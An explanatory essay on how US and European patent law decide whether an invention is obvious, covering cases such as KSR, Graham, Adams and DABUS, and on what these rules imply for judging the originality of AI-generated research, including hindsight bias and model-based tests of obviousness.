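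The hardest kind of gaming to detect is leaving out human hints. Had Alpöge not mentioned the simplified setting, the Lean code wouldn't have revealed it, and Claude would have appeared to do everything. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI has credited its recent mathematical papers to "OpenAI" and Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, but neither byline shows who suggested what. Mathematicians working on their own may instead have a motive to hide AI's help. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, and Johannes Schmitt, who helped write a declaration calling for such disclosure, says that some authors conceal it.

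Mathematicians can test whether a model needed a person's hints to solve a problem by adapting an experiment that would suit vintage models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date. The developer keeps a copy of the model from before the solution and gives it only the published statement of the problem, without internet access. If the copy also finds the solution in a reasonable number of attempts, the hints weren't necessary. If it succeeds only after being told about the simplified setting, the person who first suggested that setting supplied an important part of the method.

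## How patent law decides when a combination is more than obvious

Even if no single earlier source contains an invention, an inventor can patent it only if it would not have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Americans call this requirement nonobviousness, and Europeans call it inventive step.

A recombination can meet patent law's non-obviousness requirement. In *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that nearly all inventions "will be combinations of what, in some sense, is already known". But it thought granting patents on advances that would have happened anyway holds back progress, because such patents let one owner exclude everyone else from what ordinary practitioners were about to do. The standard goes back to 1851, when the Court rejected a patent on doorknobs made of porcelain or clay instead of wood or metal because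 it thought the change was the work of a skilful mechanic rather than an inventor. Congress wrote the requirement into statute in 1952.

### What an examiner has to establish

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (1966) tells examiners and judges to establish three facts before they decide:

1. what the relevant prior art contained;
2. how the claimed invention differs from it;
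3. what level of skill was ordinary in the field.

They then decide whether a person with that skill would have found the differences obvious at the time. They can also consider indirect evidence, such as how long people had wanted a solution.

Graham's invention was a spring clamp that let the shank of a plough (the bar that carries the blade) ride up over buried rocks. Graham had already patented one version, and the new one moved the shank from above a hinge plate to below it. Graham argued in court that this let the shank flex along its whole length. The Court replied that anyone of ordinary skill who wanted more flex would have made the same change. It also noted that Graham had never mentioned flexing to the patent office. Courts have reason to distrust advantages that a patent owner thinks of later, and a language model can now generate many of them for any rearrangement.

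Relevant prior art can come from another field. In the same opinion, the Court considered a patent on a sprayer for insecticide bottles. Its owner, Cook Chemical, argued that a patent on pouring spouts was irrelevant, but the Court held that the problem was how to close a container, whatever was inside. The Federal Circuit later allowed an examiner to use a patent on a folding bed against a folding treadmill. By the same reasoning, a paper on relapses among patients would be relevant to swarming, because both concern the time until an event.

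The skilled person is imaginary. In the KSR case, which concerned car pedals, this person had an undergraduate degree in mechanical engineering, or equivalent industry experience, and was familiar with pedal controls. The skilled person knows all the relevant prior art, including patents that no real engineer has looked up, but has only ordinary imagination. Still, the U.S. Supreme Court said that the skilled person is "not an automaton". As with the beekeeper and the medical statistician, the choice of person can change the verdict, so it is safer to fix the level of skill before comparing the invention with the prior art.

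Under the 1952 statute, how an inventor arrived at an idea makes no difference to whether it is obvious. The drafters explained in a note that long toil and a flash of genius count equally. A combination that a machine printed at random could therefore be nonobvious, although whether it would have an inventor is a separate question.

### From one rule to seven lines of reasoning

Teleflex had the rights to a patent on an adjustable accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor at a fixed pivot. It sued a rival, KSR, for adding a sensor to an adjustable pedal of its own. All the parts were old. An inventor named Asano had patented an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot, and in another patent Smith had advised mounting the sensor on a part that didn't move, so that its wires wouldn't chafe. An appeals court nevertheless sided with Teleflex. It required evidence of a specific reason to put a sensor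 on Asano's pedal, which Asano had designed to solve a different problem.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. It observed that people in many fields rarely discuss obvious techniques, and market demand often drives design more than scientific literature. A rule that looked only for published suggestions would therefore protect some of the most obvious combinations. Carmakers were switching to computer-controlled throttles, which need an electronic signal, so pedal designers had a reason to add sensors to existing pedals. Smith's advice ruled out putting the sensor on a moving part, and the pivot was the most obvious part that stayed still.

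An automated novelty check has the same weakness as the appeals court's rule if it rejects a combination only when some paper suggests it.

The USPTO's *Examples of Basic Requirements of a Prima Facie Case of Obviousness* (2024), another part of the examiners' manual, lists seven lines of reasoning that can show a combination to be obvious:

- **A.** Combining known elements by known methods, with predictable results.
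- **B.** Substituting one known element for another, with predictable results. The maker of an electric rat trap, for example, replaced its mechanical switch with a kind already found in cattle prods.
- **C.** Using a known technique to improve similar things in the same way.
- **D.** Applying a known technique to a known thing that is ready for improvement, with predictable results.
- **E.** Picking from a limited set of known options whose results people can predict, when there is good reason to expect success. Lawyers call this "obvious to try".
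- **F.** Varying known work, in the same field or another, because of design incentives or market forces, if the variation is predictable.
- **G.** Following some teaching, suggestion or motivation in the prior art.

The categories overlap, and the USPTO's *Examination Guidelines Update* (2010) adds that examiners may use other reasoning. Much of machine learning fits category F. When a new kind of model tops a leaderboard, practitioners typically apply it to the next dataset, and the leaderboard gives them an incentive to do so.

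"Obvious to try" is harder to apply to automated research. A researcher who tests five standard settings because one of them usually works is doing ordinary work. Edison had no such short list when he tested thousands of materials for a filament. If a system can test a million candidates, people may be able to predict that one will succeed but not which one. Line E requires the options to be known and predictable, which suggests that the successful candidate could still be nonobvious.

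### The findings needed to reject a combination

Line A is the one that bears most directly on recombination. To reject a claim this way, the examiner has to make these findings:

1. The prior art included every element of the claim, though not necessarily in one source, and lacked only the actual combination.
2. A skilled person could have combined the elements by known methods, and each element does in the combination merely what it does separately.
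3. A skilled person would have recognised that the results were predictable.
4. Any further facts that the particular case needs.

If the examiner can't make one of these findings, this line of reasoning fails, though another may succeed. The examiner should usually also identify a reason someone would have combined the elements. According to the USPTO's *Supporting a Rejection Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024), the strongest reason is an expected advantage, which can be as general as making a product cheaper, faster or more durable. Since nearly everyone wants those things, a reason is often easy to find, and the verdict then depends mostly on whether the result was predictable.

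Examiners must also explain why a combination is obvious. The Federal Circuit has held that calling a combination "intuitive" without further reasoning is no better than calling it obvious. An examiner can rely on common knowledge without citing a document only for facts beyond dispute, such as that people adjust a flame to the heat they need. Even then, that knowledge can never be the main evidence for a rejection. A language model's rejection of an idea as "a straightforward combination of existing techniques" would meet this standard only if it included the sources, a reason to combine them and an explanation of why the result was predictable.

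### Cases on either side of the line

In a 1969 case, an inventor had mounted a radiant-heat burner on the side of a paving machine to prevent cold joints between strips of asphalt. Road builders already used paving machines, and they already used radiant heat to soften asphalt for patches. The Supreme Court found that the burner worked independently of the other equipment, and that a separate heater used alongside an ordinary paver would have done the same job. Putting both in one machine was more convenient, but the combination was obvious because it did nothing new.

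The battery in *United States v. Adams* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1966) was also made entirely of known parts. Bert Adams put a magnesium electrode and a cuprous chloride electrode in a container that the user filled with water, and the battery gave a constant voltage and current without acid. The government, which had used the battery without telling him, argued that magnesium and cuprous chloride were known substitutes for the zinc and silver chloride in older batteries.

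But the prior art gave skilled people reasons to expect failure. It indicated that batteries which heated up in normal use, as this one did, were impractical, and that water-activated ones worked only with electrolytes that would damage magnesium. Patent lawyers say such prior art "teaches away" from the combination. Government experts at first didn't believe the battery worked, and the Court upheld the patent.

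According to the USPTO, a source teaches away from a combination only if it describes the combination as undesirable. A patent on screws for spinal surgery contained such a warning, that a rigid screw was more likely to fail in the body. The Federal Circuit held that this would have deterred a skilled person from adding a part to make the screw rigid, although the addition was mechanically possible. "Predictable" therefore means that people would have expected the combination to work for its purpose, as well as to fit together.

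A patent case over omeprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, shows that a predictable combination can still be nonobvious. The manufacturer, Astra, coated the pills so that they wouldn't disintegrate too early, then discovered that the coating was reacting with the drug and degrading it. Astra put a second layer between the drug and the coating. Such layers were well known, and there was no evidence that adding one would be difficult. But the Federal Circuit found the invention nonobvious because nobody else had recognised the problem, so nobody else had a reason to pay for an extra layer. The same argument could apply when a research system discovers an unnoticed flaw in a standard method and repairs it in a standard way.

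Crocs, the footwear company, had a patent on a foam clog with a foam heel strap. The US International Trade Commission found the combination obvious because a similar clog without a strap already existed and an earlier patent described elastic heel straps. The Federal Circuit disagreed, partly because the prior art suggested that a foam strap would stretch and be uncomfortable. Friction between the strap and the clog also held the strap in position, so that it touched the wearer's heel only when needed. The earlier patent had described that friction as a problem and recommended nylon washers to reduce it. The court said that even if every element had been known, the combination "yielded more than predictable results".

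The paving machine and the Adams battery both contained only known parts, so counting new parts would not distinguish them. They differed in what informed people would have expected before anyone tried the combination. Such expectations also distinguish an AI system's proposals from one another, and a novelty check can't determine those expectations from a proposal alone.

### Whether a skilled person would have done it

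The European Patent Office uses a more structured method, which the EPO's *Problem-solution approach* divides into three stages:

1. The examiner chooses the closest prior art, which EPO training material describes as the most promising starting point for developing the invention.
2. The examiner works out the technical problem. According to the EPO's *Inventive step*, this means identifying what the invention achieves compared with the closest prior art, then defining the problem as how to achieve it.
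3. The examiner considers whether a skilled person, starting from that prior art and facing that problem, would have found the solution obvious.

At the last stage, the EPO's *Could-would approach* tests whether a skilled person would have made the change, not just whether they could have. The change is obvious only if something in the prior art would have prompted the person to make it in the hope of some improvement, though the prompt can be implicit. For example, a shoe designer could easily have cut a heel strap out of foam, but probably wouldn't have after reading that foam stretches.

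This distinction matters for language models, which could generate an enormous number of combinations. epi Information's *Generative AI and the problem solution approach* argues that whether a model could have produced a solution is irrelevant, because only what people had made public counts as prior art.

At the second stage, the examiner must take care not to include part of the solution in the problem. If the problem is defined as "how to protect omeprazole from its own coating", a protective layer looks like the natural answer, because the question already contains the difficult part, which was recognising that the coating harms the drug. A reviewer can make the same mistake when summarising an AI paper's problem after reading its solution.

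A solution that takes many steps can still be obvious under the European rules if each step is obvious given what the skilled person has done so far and what remains to be done. So the length of an agent's run is not evidence of inventiveness. But a long chain of steps is likely only if each step is very likely. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and a skilled person would make the right choice at each one 80% of the time. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

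Europe's Unified Patent Court set out its own framework for judging obviousness in two appeal rulings in November 2025. Mondaq's *EPO vs UPC inventive step* calls it clear, while Managing IP's *Inventive step at the UPC* warns that it looks "deceivingly similar" to the European Patent Office's method. Europe therefore has more than one official way to decide whether the same combination was obvious.

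### Evidence from what happened around the invention

Objective evidence that a combination was not obvious includes a long-felt need, other people's failures, experts' disbelief, unexpected results, copying by competitors and commercial success. Judges often find it easier to assess how people behaved than to assess the technology, and this evidence can also guard against hindsight.

Long-felt need, others' failures and strong sales don't always show that an invention was more than obvious. In the sprayer case, insecticide makers had long wanted a sprayer that they could ship already fitted to the bottle. Calmar had tried to make one without complete success. Cook Chemical's version worked and sold well. The U.S. Supreme Court still found it obvious, because it differed only slightly from older devices and its seal closely resembled one on a pouring spout in a 1953 patent. The Court treated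 failures from before that patent was available as irrelevant.

Failures therefore count only if the people who failed had access to what the successful inventor used. If an AI system solves a problem with a dataset released last month, ten years of failed attempts without that dataset are weak evidence that the solution was clever.

The evidence also has to concern the part of the invention that is new. A company with a patent on auctioning municipal bonds through an ordinary web browser offered evidence of praise, copying, commercial success and experts' scepticism. The Federal Circuit gave this evidence little weight because it didn't match what the patent claimed. Praise for a language model's paper might likewise be for the fluent writing or the fame of the model's developer, rather than for anything new in the paper.

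The European Patent Office's *Long-felt need; commercial success* accepts a long-felt need as an indication of inventive step, but not commercial success alone. The law firm CMS notes that the success must come from the invention's technical features rather than advertising, and quotes the office's appeal boards, which say such indicators matter only "in cases of doubt".

An unexpected benefit may be only a bonus, which doesn't show that an invention is non-obvious. According to xepc.eu's *Unexpected technical effect; bonus effect*, a copy of older European guidelines, this can happen when a skilled person would have arrived at the invention anyway, for example because there was no alternative. If only one sensor fits inside a beehive, using it there is obvious, even if it also turns out to detect disease.

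### The beehive proposal, judged twice

Suppose an AI system proposes to study swarming using survival analysis, with night temperature as a possible cause. The skilled person is an agricultural scientist trained in statistics. Whether the proposal is obvious depends on what had already happened in the field.

In one version, earlier researchers compared average swarming dates and complained that they had to leave out colonies that never swarmed. Survival analysis can include those colonies, and any statistics package can run it.

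In the other version, three teams have tried survival analysis on hives and reported that it doesn't work. The standard model treats colonies as independent, but neighbouring colonies tended to swarm within days of each other, apparently because one set off the next. A textbook now advises against the method. The system uses it anyway, and its model accurately predicts swarming in apiaries that weren't used to fit it. Neighbouring colonies had been responding to the same warm nights, and they are close to independent once the model includes night temperature.

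| Finding | Predictable version | Unpredictable version |
|---|---|---|
| Every element is known | Yes | Yes |
| Known methods can combine them, and each keeps its function | Yes | Only partly: night temperature also removes the dependence between neighbours |
| A skilled person would have predicted the result | Yes, the method would give usable estimates | No, three teams had reported failure |
| There was a reason to combine them | Yes, to stop losing data | The textbook gave a reason not to |
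| Verdict | Obvious | Probably nonobvious |

The closest precedent is omeprazole, where the remedy was routine but the problem was unknown. Adding a shared cause is also a standard remedy when cases are not independent, but nobody had suspected night temperature. If someone had, a statistician would have a strong objection that the remedy was routine.

Both versions of the proposal would have the same one-sentence summary, so a check based only on that summary must give them the same verdict. A judge could do better by describing the planned study to several specialists and recording their predictions before they see the result. If nine out of ten expect it to work and can explain why, it was probably obvious.

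An owner can make a predictable combination look more than obvious in several ways. The simplest is to leave out the closest source. In the KSR case, the patent office rejected a broader claim as an obvious combination, then allowed the narrower one because it included a fixed pivot. The applicant hadn't listed Asano's patent, which also had a fixed pivot, and the examiner never considered it. An owner could also have a model write a background section that exaggerates earlier doubts, so that an ordinary success seems to defy expert opinion. Judges should therefore read the supposed warnings in the original papers.

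Adding a pointless step could also make a combination seem non-obvious, because nobody would have had a reason to include it. In patent law this usually gains the applicant little, since competitors can avoid the claim by leaving the step out. Journals don't have this protection against needlessly complicated methods. The European approach does provide a safeguard, because it requires the problem to reflect what the invention achieves, and a pointless step doesn't help solve that problem.

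### What does not carry over to science

US patents cover processes, machines, manufactured articles, compositions of matter and improvements to them. Courts exclude abstract ideas and laws of nature. A new theory of gravity would therefore be unpatentable, however surprising, and so would the finding alone that bee colonies swarm earlier in warm hives. As a result, courts have often ruled on whether products such as pedals and footwear are obvious, but almost never on whether a theory or a lemma is.

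Predictability also means something different in mathematics. Most mathematicians believed Fermat's Last Theorem before Wiles proved it, but they couldn't predict which argument would prove it. A judge of mathematical work should therefore consider whether a skilled person would have expected the method to succeed, rather than whether they would have expected the theorem to be true.

The patent test works badly for negative results. An invention has to be useful, so an inventor can't patent the discovery that a promising combination fails. In science, that failure can be important if well-informed people expected success. A journal could still compare results with prior expectations, but count unexpected failures as well as unexpected successes. If specialists had expected survival analysis to work on hives, a careful demonstration that it didn't would be more informative than another success.

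Some research is worth doing even when the outcome is predictable. Researchers may be fairly sure that a treatment works before a large trial, but doctors still need the trial to know how well it works and how often it causes harm. Replications are valuable for similar reasons. The patent office can refuse obvious inventions because ordinary practitioners will probably make them without the incentive of a patent. An obvious experiment may not be run, however, because someone has to pay for it and may get little credit.

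Patent law also penalizes obviousness more strictly because a patent lets its owner exclude others. A paper on an obvious combination leaves everyone free to use it, and the main harm is the time it takes from reviewers and readers. A journal can therefore reasonably publish the predictable version of the beehive study for its finding about warm nights, as long as the authors don't present the use of survival analysis as an advance.

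## How reliable obviousness judgments are when AI is in common use

To decide whether an invention was obvious, a patent examiner has to judge what people would have predicted before they knew about it. But the examiner has already read the application. Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was after learning it, can make a good invention look routine. The same bias can affect a reviewer reading an AI system's finished paper.

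### Judging after seeing the answer

Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, tested for hindsight bias with law students. One group read about a problem and the relevant prior art, then said whether a solution would be obvious. A second group also read a brief description of the inventor's solution, and a much larger share of that group called the invention obvious. Mandel concluded that hindsight distorts patent decisions more than it distorts other legal judgments. Jury instructions that warned against hindsight didn't reduce the effect, and the kind of objective evidence that courts use, such as commercial success, didn't eliminate it.

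A year later, in *Patently Non-Obvious II*, Mandel examined whether the legal rules reduce hindsight bias. Critics said the Federal Circuit's old rule, which required a specific reason to combine known parts, led people to call obvious inventions nonobvious. Mandel found no sign of this, but also no clear sign that the rule reduced hindsight bias. The factual findings that the Supreme Court required in the plough case didn't solve the problem either. Mandel recommended keeping the rule and splitting the patent office's decision on obviousness into two parts, but the Supreme Court relaxed the rule in the KSR case.

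Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious after All*, object to treating the gap between the two groups as bias. They point out that an inventor's solution doesn't come after the invention, so looking at it isn't literally hindsight. Courts also freely use facts that do come later, such as a product's sales. In their view, what matters is whether seeing the solution makes the verdict more accurate.

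Suppose that 30% of the first group and 70% of the second call an invention obvious. If it was obvious, the first group made more mistakes. Law students could easily miss a solution that any engineer would have seen, and describing it to them might correct their ignorance. To test whether the description corrected their judgment or biased it, an experimenter would need engineers as participants and independent evidence of what was obvious, such as several teams having arrived at the same design separately. Still, Mandel's results are good evidence that judgments of obviousness depend heavily on what people have already seen, whichever group was closer to the truth.

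Court records also suggest that judges have applied the obviousness standard differently over time. According to Lunney and Johnson, when patent owners sued and lost on appeal between the 1940s and 1982, obviousness was the reason about 65% of the time. After Congress created the Federal Circuit in 1982, the share fell below 15% on average, and in 2005 it was under 5%. It rose to nearly 20% after KSR. These are shares of the losses, so they also depend on how often owners lost for other reasons. But the requirement had been in the statute since 1952, and Lunney and Johnson think fear of hindsight was one reason judges enforced it less.

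### Which examiner, and which office

Lemley and Sampat's *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* followed 9,960 US applications filed in January 2001, 72% of which had become patents by June 2008. More experienced examiners cited less prior art, granted more applications and were more likely to grant them without any rejection. Supervisors mostly assign applications by examiners' technical background and workload, and Lemley and Sampat found no sign that experienced examiners had received better applications.

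An examiner spends only about 18 hours on an application, spread over several years. At the time of the study, examiners earned credit for first decisions and closed cases but not for searching. Those in the sample added an average of 5.75 citations to earlier patents for each patent they granted, but only about one citation to any other publication for every six patents. Citing so few other publications would be a serious weakness in judging automated research, because the closest earlier work will often be a scientific paper.

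Lemley and Sampat's grant rates combine every reason for refusing a patent. Schuster (2023), in *The Patent Examiner Sweepstakes*, separated novelty from obviousness. Overall, examiners disagreed about as much on one as on the other, but there was some evidence that experienced examiners varied less than newer ones in judging novelty and more in judging obviousness.

Feedback may explain the difference. Anyone who reads a document can show that an examiner was wrong to say it contains every element of a claim. But an examiner who misjudges what a skilled person would have thought may never find out, so years of practice could just strengthen personal habits. If so, hiring more experienced reviewers would make a journal's verdicts on copying more consistent, but not its verdicts on obviousness.

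Because disagreement among examiners doesn't show which of them is right, Schuster compared US decisions with the European Patent Office's decisions on the same inventions, and counted the European decision as correct. By this measure, stricter US examiners were right more often, both when they granted patents and when they refused them. But the European office uses a different method for judging obviousness, and an applicant may amend the claims differently in each place, so a US decision can differ from the European one without being wrong. Matching decisions can also both be wrong, because examiners at both offices read about the invention before judging it and may be influenced by hindsight.

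Expert advice helps patent examiners a little. In *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*, Ho and Ouellette (2020) ran a three-year randomised experiment in which 336 prominent scientists agreed to comment on pending US applications. The researchers edited the comments to meet the patent office's rules, then submitted them. Examiners who received comments searched more, cited more scientific literature and were less likely to grant the application at their first decision. The effects were much weaker than advocates of peer review had expected, and the costs were much higher, partly because it took so much work to make the scientists' remarks usable by examiners.

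A lower grant rate is an improvement only if the extra refusals are correct, which the experiment didn't establish. The scientists could point to papers the examiner had missed, but they had also seen the invention, so they were as prone to hindsight bias as the examiner. Recording specialists' predictions before they see the result, as in the beehive example, would avoid that problem.

### When the skilled person has an AI

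Even an examiner free of hindsight bias would have to decide what tools the skilled person is assumed to have. In *Everything Is Obvious*, Abbott (2019) argues that once people in a field routinely use inventive machines, the skilled person should be defined as someone who uses one. More inventions would then be obvious, because the skilled person could get them by asking the machine.

US law already takes available tools into account in judging obviousness. In a 2009 case about isolating a gene, the Federal Circuit considered the reliable cloning techniques available at the time, which had made a once unpredictable result predictable. IPWatchdog's *AI and the Level of Ordinary Skill* describes a drug researcher who in 2015 would have screened a few thousand compounds over several months, but in 2025 could screen millions in days. It would be odd to judge the 2025 researcher's results by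 what was difficult in 2015.

Critics dispute the part of Abbott's argument about when a tool becomes ordinary. Some say the best systems are too expensive for most inventors to use. Ni (2026), in *The Struggling Hypothetical*, replies that US courts have accepted that a technique can be routine even if it takes a lot of time and money.

Ni also discusses *AliveCor v. Apple* (2025), a health technology dispute in which the Federal Circuit held that the skilled person could apply known machine-learning techniques beyond the exact uses described in earlier documents. The holding is only a small step toward Abbott's position, because an engineer who knows how to add machine learning to a health monitor doesn't necessarily have a machine that would generate the idea for the monitor.

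Ni shows that AI could also make obviousness too hard to prove. Drug companies keep their best models and data secret, and secret material isn't prior art. The skilled person therefore has only public tools, which may be much weaker. A court could see a molecule as a surprising discovery even though the company's private model ranked it first within an hour, and the company could get a patent for work that was routine in its own laboratory.

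Legal scholars have proposed several other standards, and Ni finds problems with all of them:

| Whose ability sets the standard | Ni's objection |
|---|---|
| An ordinary person with whatever AI is normal in the field | There is no reliable way to measure what this person could do |
| A person with the best model available | US law requires ordinary skill, and it is hard to establish later which model was best at a given date |
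| The machine itself | Someone has to choose the machine and its data |
| A person skilled in choosing algorithms and training data | This judges how the inventor worked rather than the invention, and may expose trade secrets |
| A person who could have noticed the problem | AI can find unnoticed problems too, and there may have been another reason to try the solution |

Ni would eventually replace the nonobviousness requirement for new drugs with "inventive commercial viability", which combines technical inventiveness with the prospect of a marketable product. The patent office would decide whether a drug qualifies, with advice from the Food and Drug Administration. This might give companies better incentives to develop drugs, but it wouldn't help anyone judge a theorem or the beehive study, because neither has a market.

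In *Flash of Inspiration*, Perritt (2026) accepts that the skilled person will have AI but denies that everything will become obvious. He contrasts Thomas Edison's methodical experiments with Nikola Tesla's sudden idea for an alternating-current motor. AI can reproduce methodical work, he argues, but can't have flashes of insight, so inventions that depend on them will remain nonobvious.

This distinction is hard to apply. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the chain of √X lifts in the Riemann proof, which looks more like insight than patient testing. But Claude tried 650 ideas that failed before reaching its earlier result about zeta zeros, and a reader who saw only the successful idea might mistake a long search for a flash of insight. US law also disregards how an inventor arrived at an invention. Perritt's argument is stronger if "flash" means something that systematic work with an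 AI wouldn't predictably produce. An examiner could then try to produce the invention through such work, without deciding whether machines have insight.

The US patent office hasn't adopted Abbott's standard. In its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the office asked the public how AI affects the skilled person. Some earlier commenters had wanted it to presume that anything an AI contributed was obvious, while others thought that using AI shouldn't count against an invention at all.

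At a public session in April 2026, USPTO officials said the AI tools the office was developing for examiners apply the conventional standard of a skilled person, not one with a wide-ranging AI tool (Messinger, *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool*). Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO’s AI Rollout* (2026) adds that the office was watching the issue and might publish guidance. The USPTO's list of current AI guidance, *Artificial intelligence resources*, covers inventorship and several other subjects but not obviousness.

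### Obvious with the model, surprising without it

An output that wouldn't be obvious to experts working without AI can be obvious to anyone with the model that produced it. In the unpredictable version of the beehive study, survival analysis worked after three teams had failed with it. But if a model almost always suggests the successful remedy when someone describes the failures, the next researcher to ask it would probably have got the same answer.

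Which comparison to use depends on what the verdict is for. A patent office wants to know whether ordinary practitioners would soon have made the invention anyway, so it has good reason to assume they have the tools they normally use. A journal might do the same when deciding how much credit an idea deserves. People measuring AI progress need a standard that doesn't rise as the models improve. If they judged each model's ideas against what people could do with that model, everything it readily produced would count as obvious, and they would record little progress however much it discovered.

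An evaluator could check whether an idea is obvious with a model by asking comparable models the same question many times:

1. Write down the problem as people understood it before the output appeared, without hints from the solution.
2. Choose models that researchers in the field commonly used at that time, with training cutoffs before the idea became public, and turn off web search.
3. Fix in advance what an answer must contain to count as the same idea.
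4. Ask each model for its single best proposal, perhaps a hundred times, starting a new session each time.
5. Have judges who don't know which answers came from which model count the matches.

If 85 of 100 answers from a model contain the idea, it was probably obvious to anyone with that model. This proportion estimates *p* in Simonton's formula, the probability that an idea comes to mind at the start, for a model instead of a person.

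A count of zero is harder to interpret. If the idea never appears in 100 independent answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a company that asked 10,000 times might get the idea about 300 times, but it would still have to pick it out from about 9,700 other answers. It therefore makes sense to ask for one best proposal instead of a long list.

Step 3 can change the verdict. Suppose 85 answers to the beehive problem recommend looking for a shared cause of swarming, but only four mention night temperature. The proposal looks obvious if the idea is described as "add a shared cause", and much less obvious if it is described as "add night temperature". The evaluator should use the level of detail at which the paper claims its advance, and should choose it before reading any answers, as when dividing an invention into elements.

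A kind of hindsight can also affect the models' judgments. Perritt's article includes Claude's assessment of whether William Shockley's ideas for the transistor were obvious. Claude was trained on decades of writing in which transistors are commonplace, and telling it to ignore them wouldn't reliably help. Ni describes a proposal for the patent office to keep its own generative models, perhaps indexed by month or day, so examiners could query one from the right period. This would work for recent inventions if developers supplied the models, but assessing Shockley's would require someone to train a capable model on text from before the transistor.

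An idea can also have a low count for reasons other than originality. A model may repeat a fashionable approach 90 times and hardly ever mention an older one that every specialist knows. Nonsensical ideas will be rare too. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent research teams, because the models have learned from much of the same text. Ni also notes that a model can give very different outputs to identical instructions, so an evaluator would learn little from a handful of attempts.

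Single answers will underestimate what a research agent can reach by running code and correcting its mistakes. Repeating full runs would be fairer, but a hundred of them would cost $112,000 at the FARS price. An evaluator could use single answers for most papers and full runs only when a lot depends on the verdict.

Before relying on this test, an evaluator should try it on ideas for which specialists had recorded their predictions in advance. If ideas that most specialists foresaw appear in, say, 70% of the models' answers and ideas that surprised them appear in 5%, the count measures something close to ordinary obviousness. If the two groups appear equally often, it mostly measures the models' habits.

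An owner could game the test by describing the problem so vaguely that no model would find the solution, or by choosing a weak model for comparison. The owner's private model might also produce the idea far more often than any public one, a concern Ni raises about drug patents. The evaluator should therefore write the question, choose the models, and ask the owner for logs of how many attempts the original system made.

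### Redrafting, refiling and flooding the record

AI also makes it easier for applicants to focus on persuading the examiner instead of improving the invention. In Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former lawyers at Google and Meta say experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer AI-drafted patents to human-drafted ones. Perritt thinks models such as Claude are already close to examiners at analysing obviousness. An applicant could therefore have one model play the examiner while another rewrites the claims until the first no longer finds a reason to combine the sources.

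Rewriting a claim improves the application if it narrows the claim to what the inventor added, but it hides the closest prior art if it only replaces familiar terms with unfamiliar ones. A reviewer can reduce this problem by having someone restate the contribution in ordinary technical language, then judging the restatement.

Applicants can also keep trying after a rejection. A US examiner must allow a claim unless there is a proper basis for rejecting it, and Lemley and Sampat point out that even a "final" rejection doesn't end the process. The applicant can still amend the claims, ask for an interview or file a continuation, which is a further application based on the original one. As with rewording an idea for a novelty check, each attempt gives an obvious claim another chance of being allowed, and the applicant learns from each rejection.

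Ni describes a more profitable use of continuations. A drug company can return to the text of an old application, claim small variations on its original molecule and keep the original filing date. AI can search neighbouring molecules for variations that the old text arguably covers. The continuation is judged against the prior art at the original filing date, and against a skilled person with the tools available then. By the time it files the continuation, the company may know what rivals are selling and can write its new claims to cover their products.

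Research papers have no equivalent of patent continuations, but a rejected author can reword a paper and send it to another journal. Journals could ask for earlier reviews with each submission, although an author could omit them. Funders can enforce disclosure more easily because they can keep their own record of applications and compare new ones with those they have refused.

A company that wants to stop its rivals getting patents could instead publish huge numbers of machine-generated ideas as prior art. Writing one paragraph on each of the fifty million pairs in the earlier example would cost $500,000 at a cent per paragraph. Most of the ideas would be worthless, but the company wouldn't need to know which were good, because it could wait for a rival to apply for a patent and then search its collection for a match.

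In its 2024 request for comments, the USPTO asked whether AI-generated text that no human has checked should count as prior art. A publication is prior art only if interested people with ordinary skill could find it with reasonable diligence, and a large enough volume of such text might make everything in it harder to find. Examiners also presume that a disclosure would work unless the applicant proves otherwise, which is generous to unchecked text that may contain invented facts. Even a description of a device that doesn't work can count towards obviousness for whatever it does teach. The office raised these issues as questions and took no position.

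An AI developer could use the same trick to falsely claim scientific priority, by publishing a million machine-written hypotheses today and announcing in five years that its system had predicted a famous discovery. To prevent this, evaluators could count a mass-produced idea as earlier work only if someone who had the problem but not the solution could have found it and seen a reason to take it seriously. The line "Survival analysis, swarming of bees" in a list of fifty million would not qualify, because a beekeeper would have to know the idea already to look for it.

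## What the AI inventorship cases decide about who had the idea

A patent application has to say who made the invention, because the right to the patent starts with the inventor. In 2018 Stephen Thaler, an American AI researcher, filed two UK applications and then told the patent office that no person had made either invention. He credited a machine called DABUS, short for "device for the autonomous bootstrapping of unified sentience", and claimed the right to the patents as the machine's owner. Abbott, the law professor who wants patent law's hypothetical skilled person to have an inventive machine, leads Thaler's legal team. The team's website, the Artificial Inventor Project, lists filings in 18 jurisdictions.

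One invention is a food or drink container with a fractal wall, whose pits and bulges let containers lock together. The other is an emergency light that flashes about four times a second in a pattern meant to attract attention. Thaler said that DABUS had received only general training in the field, that nobody had built it to solve a particular problem, and that it had recognised for itself that the results were new and important. If this were all true, it would be good evidence of what AI could invent in 2018. But most of the rulings are only about whether the law lets an applicant name a machine as the inventor.

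### Whether an applicant can name a machine

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the US patent office's refusal to accept an AI system as an inventor. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court read to mean a human being. It didn't need to consider the nature of invention to reach that result. Inside Global Tech (2022) points out that the court left open whether an AI system can contribute to an invention that a person made. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

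The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). It held that an inventor must be a natural person and that owning a machine does not give anyone the right to patent what it produces. One of the three Court of Appeal judges who heard the case earlier would have let the applications proceed because Thaler had honestly stated his belief about who the inventor was.

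The UK Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that DABUS had made the inventions, a question it said had "never been investigated". It also accepted "for present purposes" that the inventions were new and not obvious. The court said the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool.

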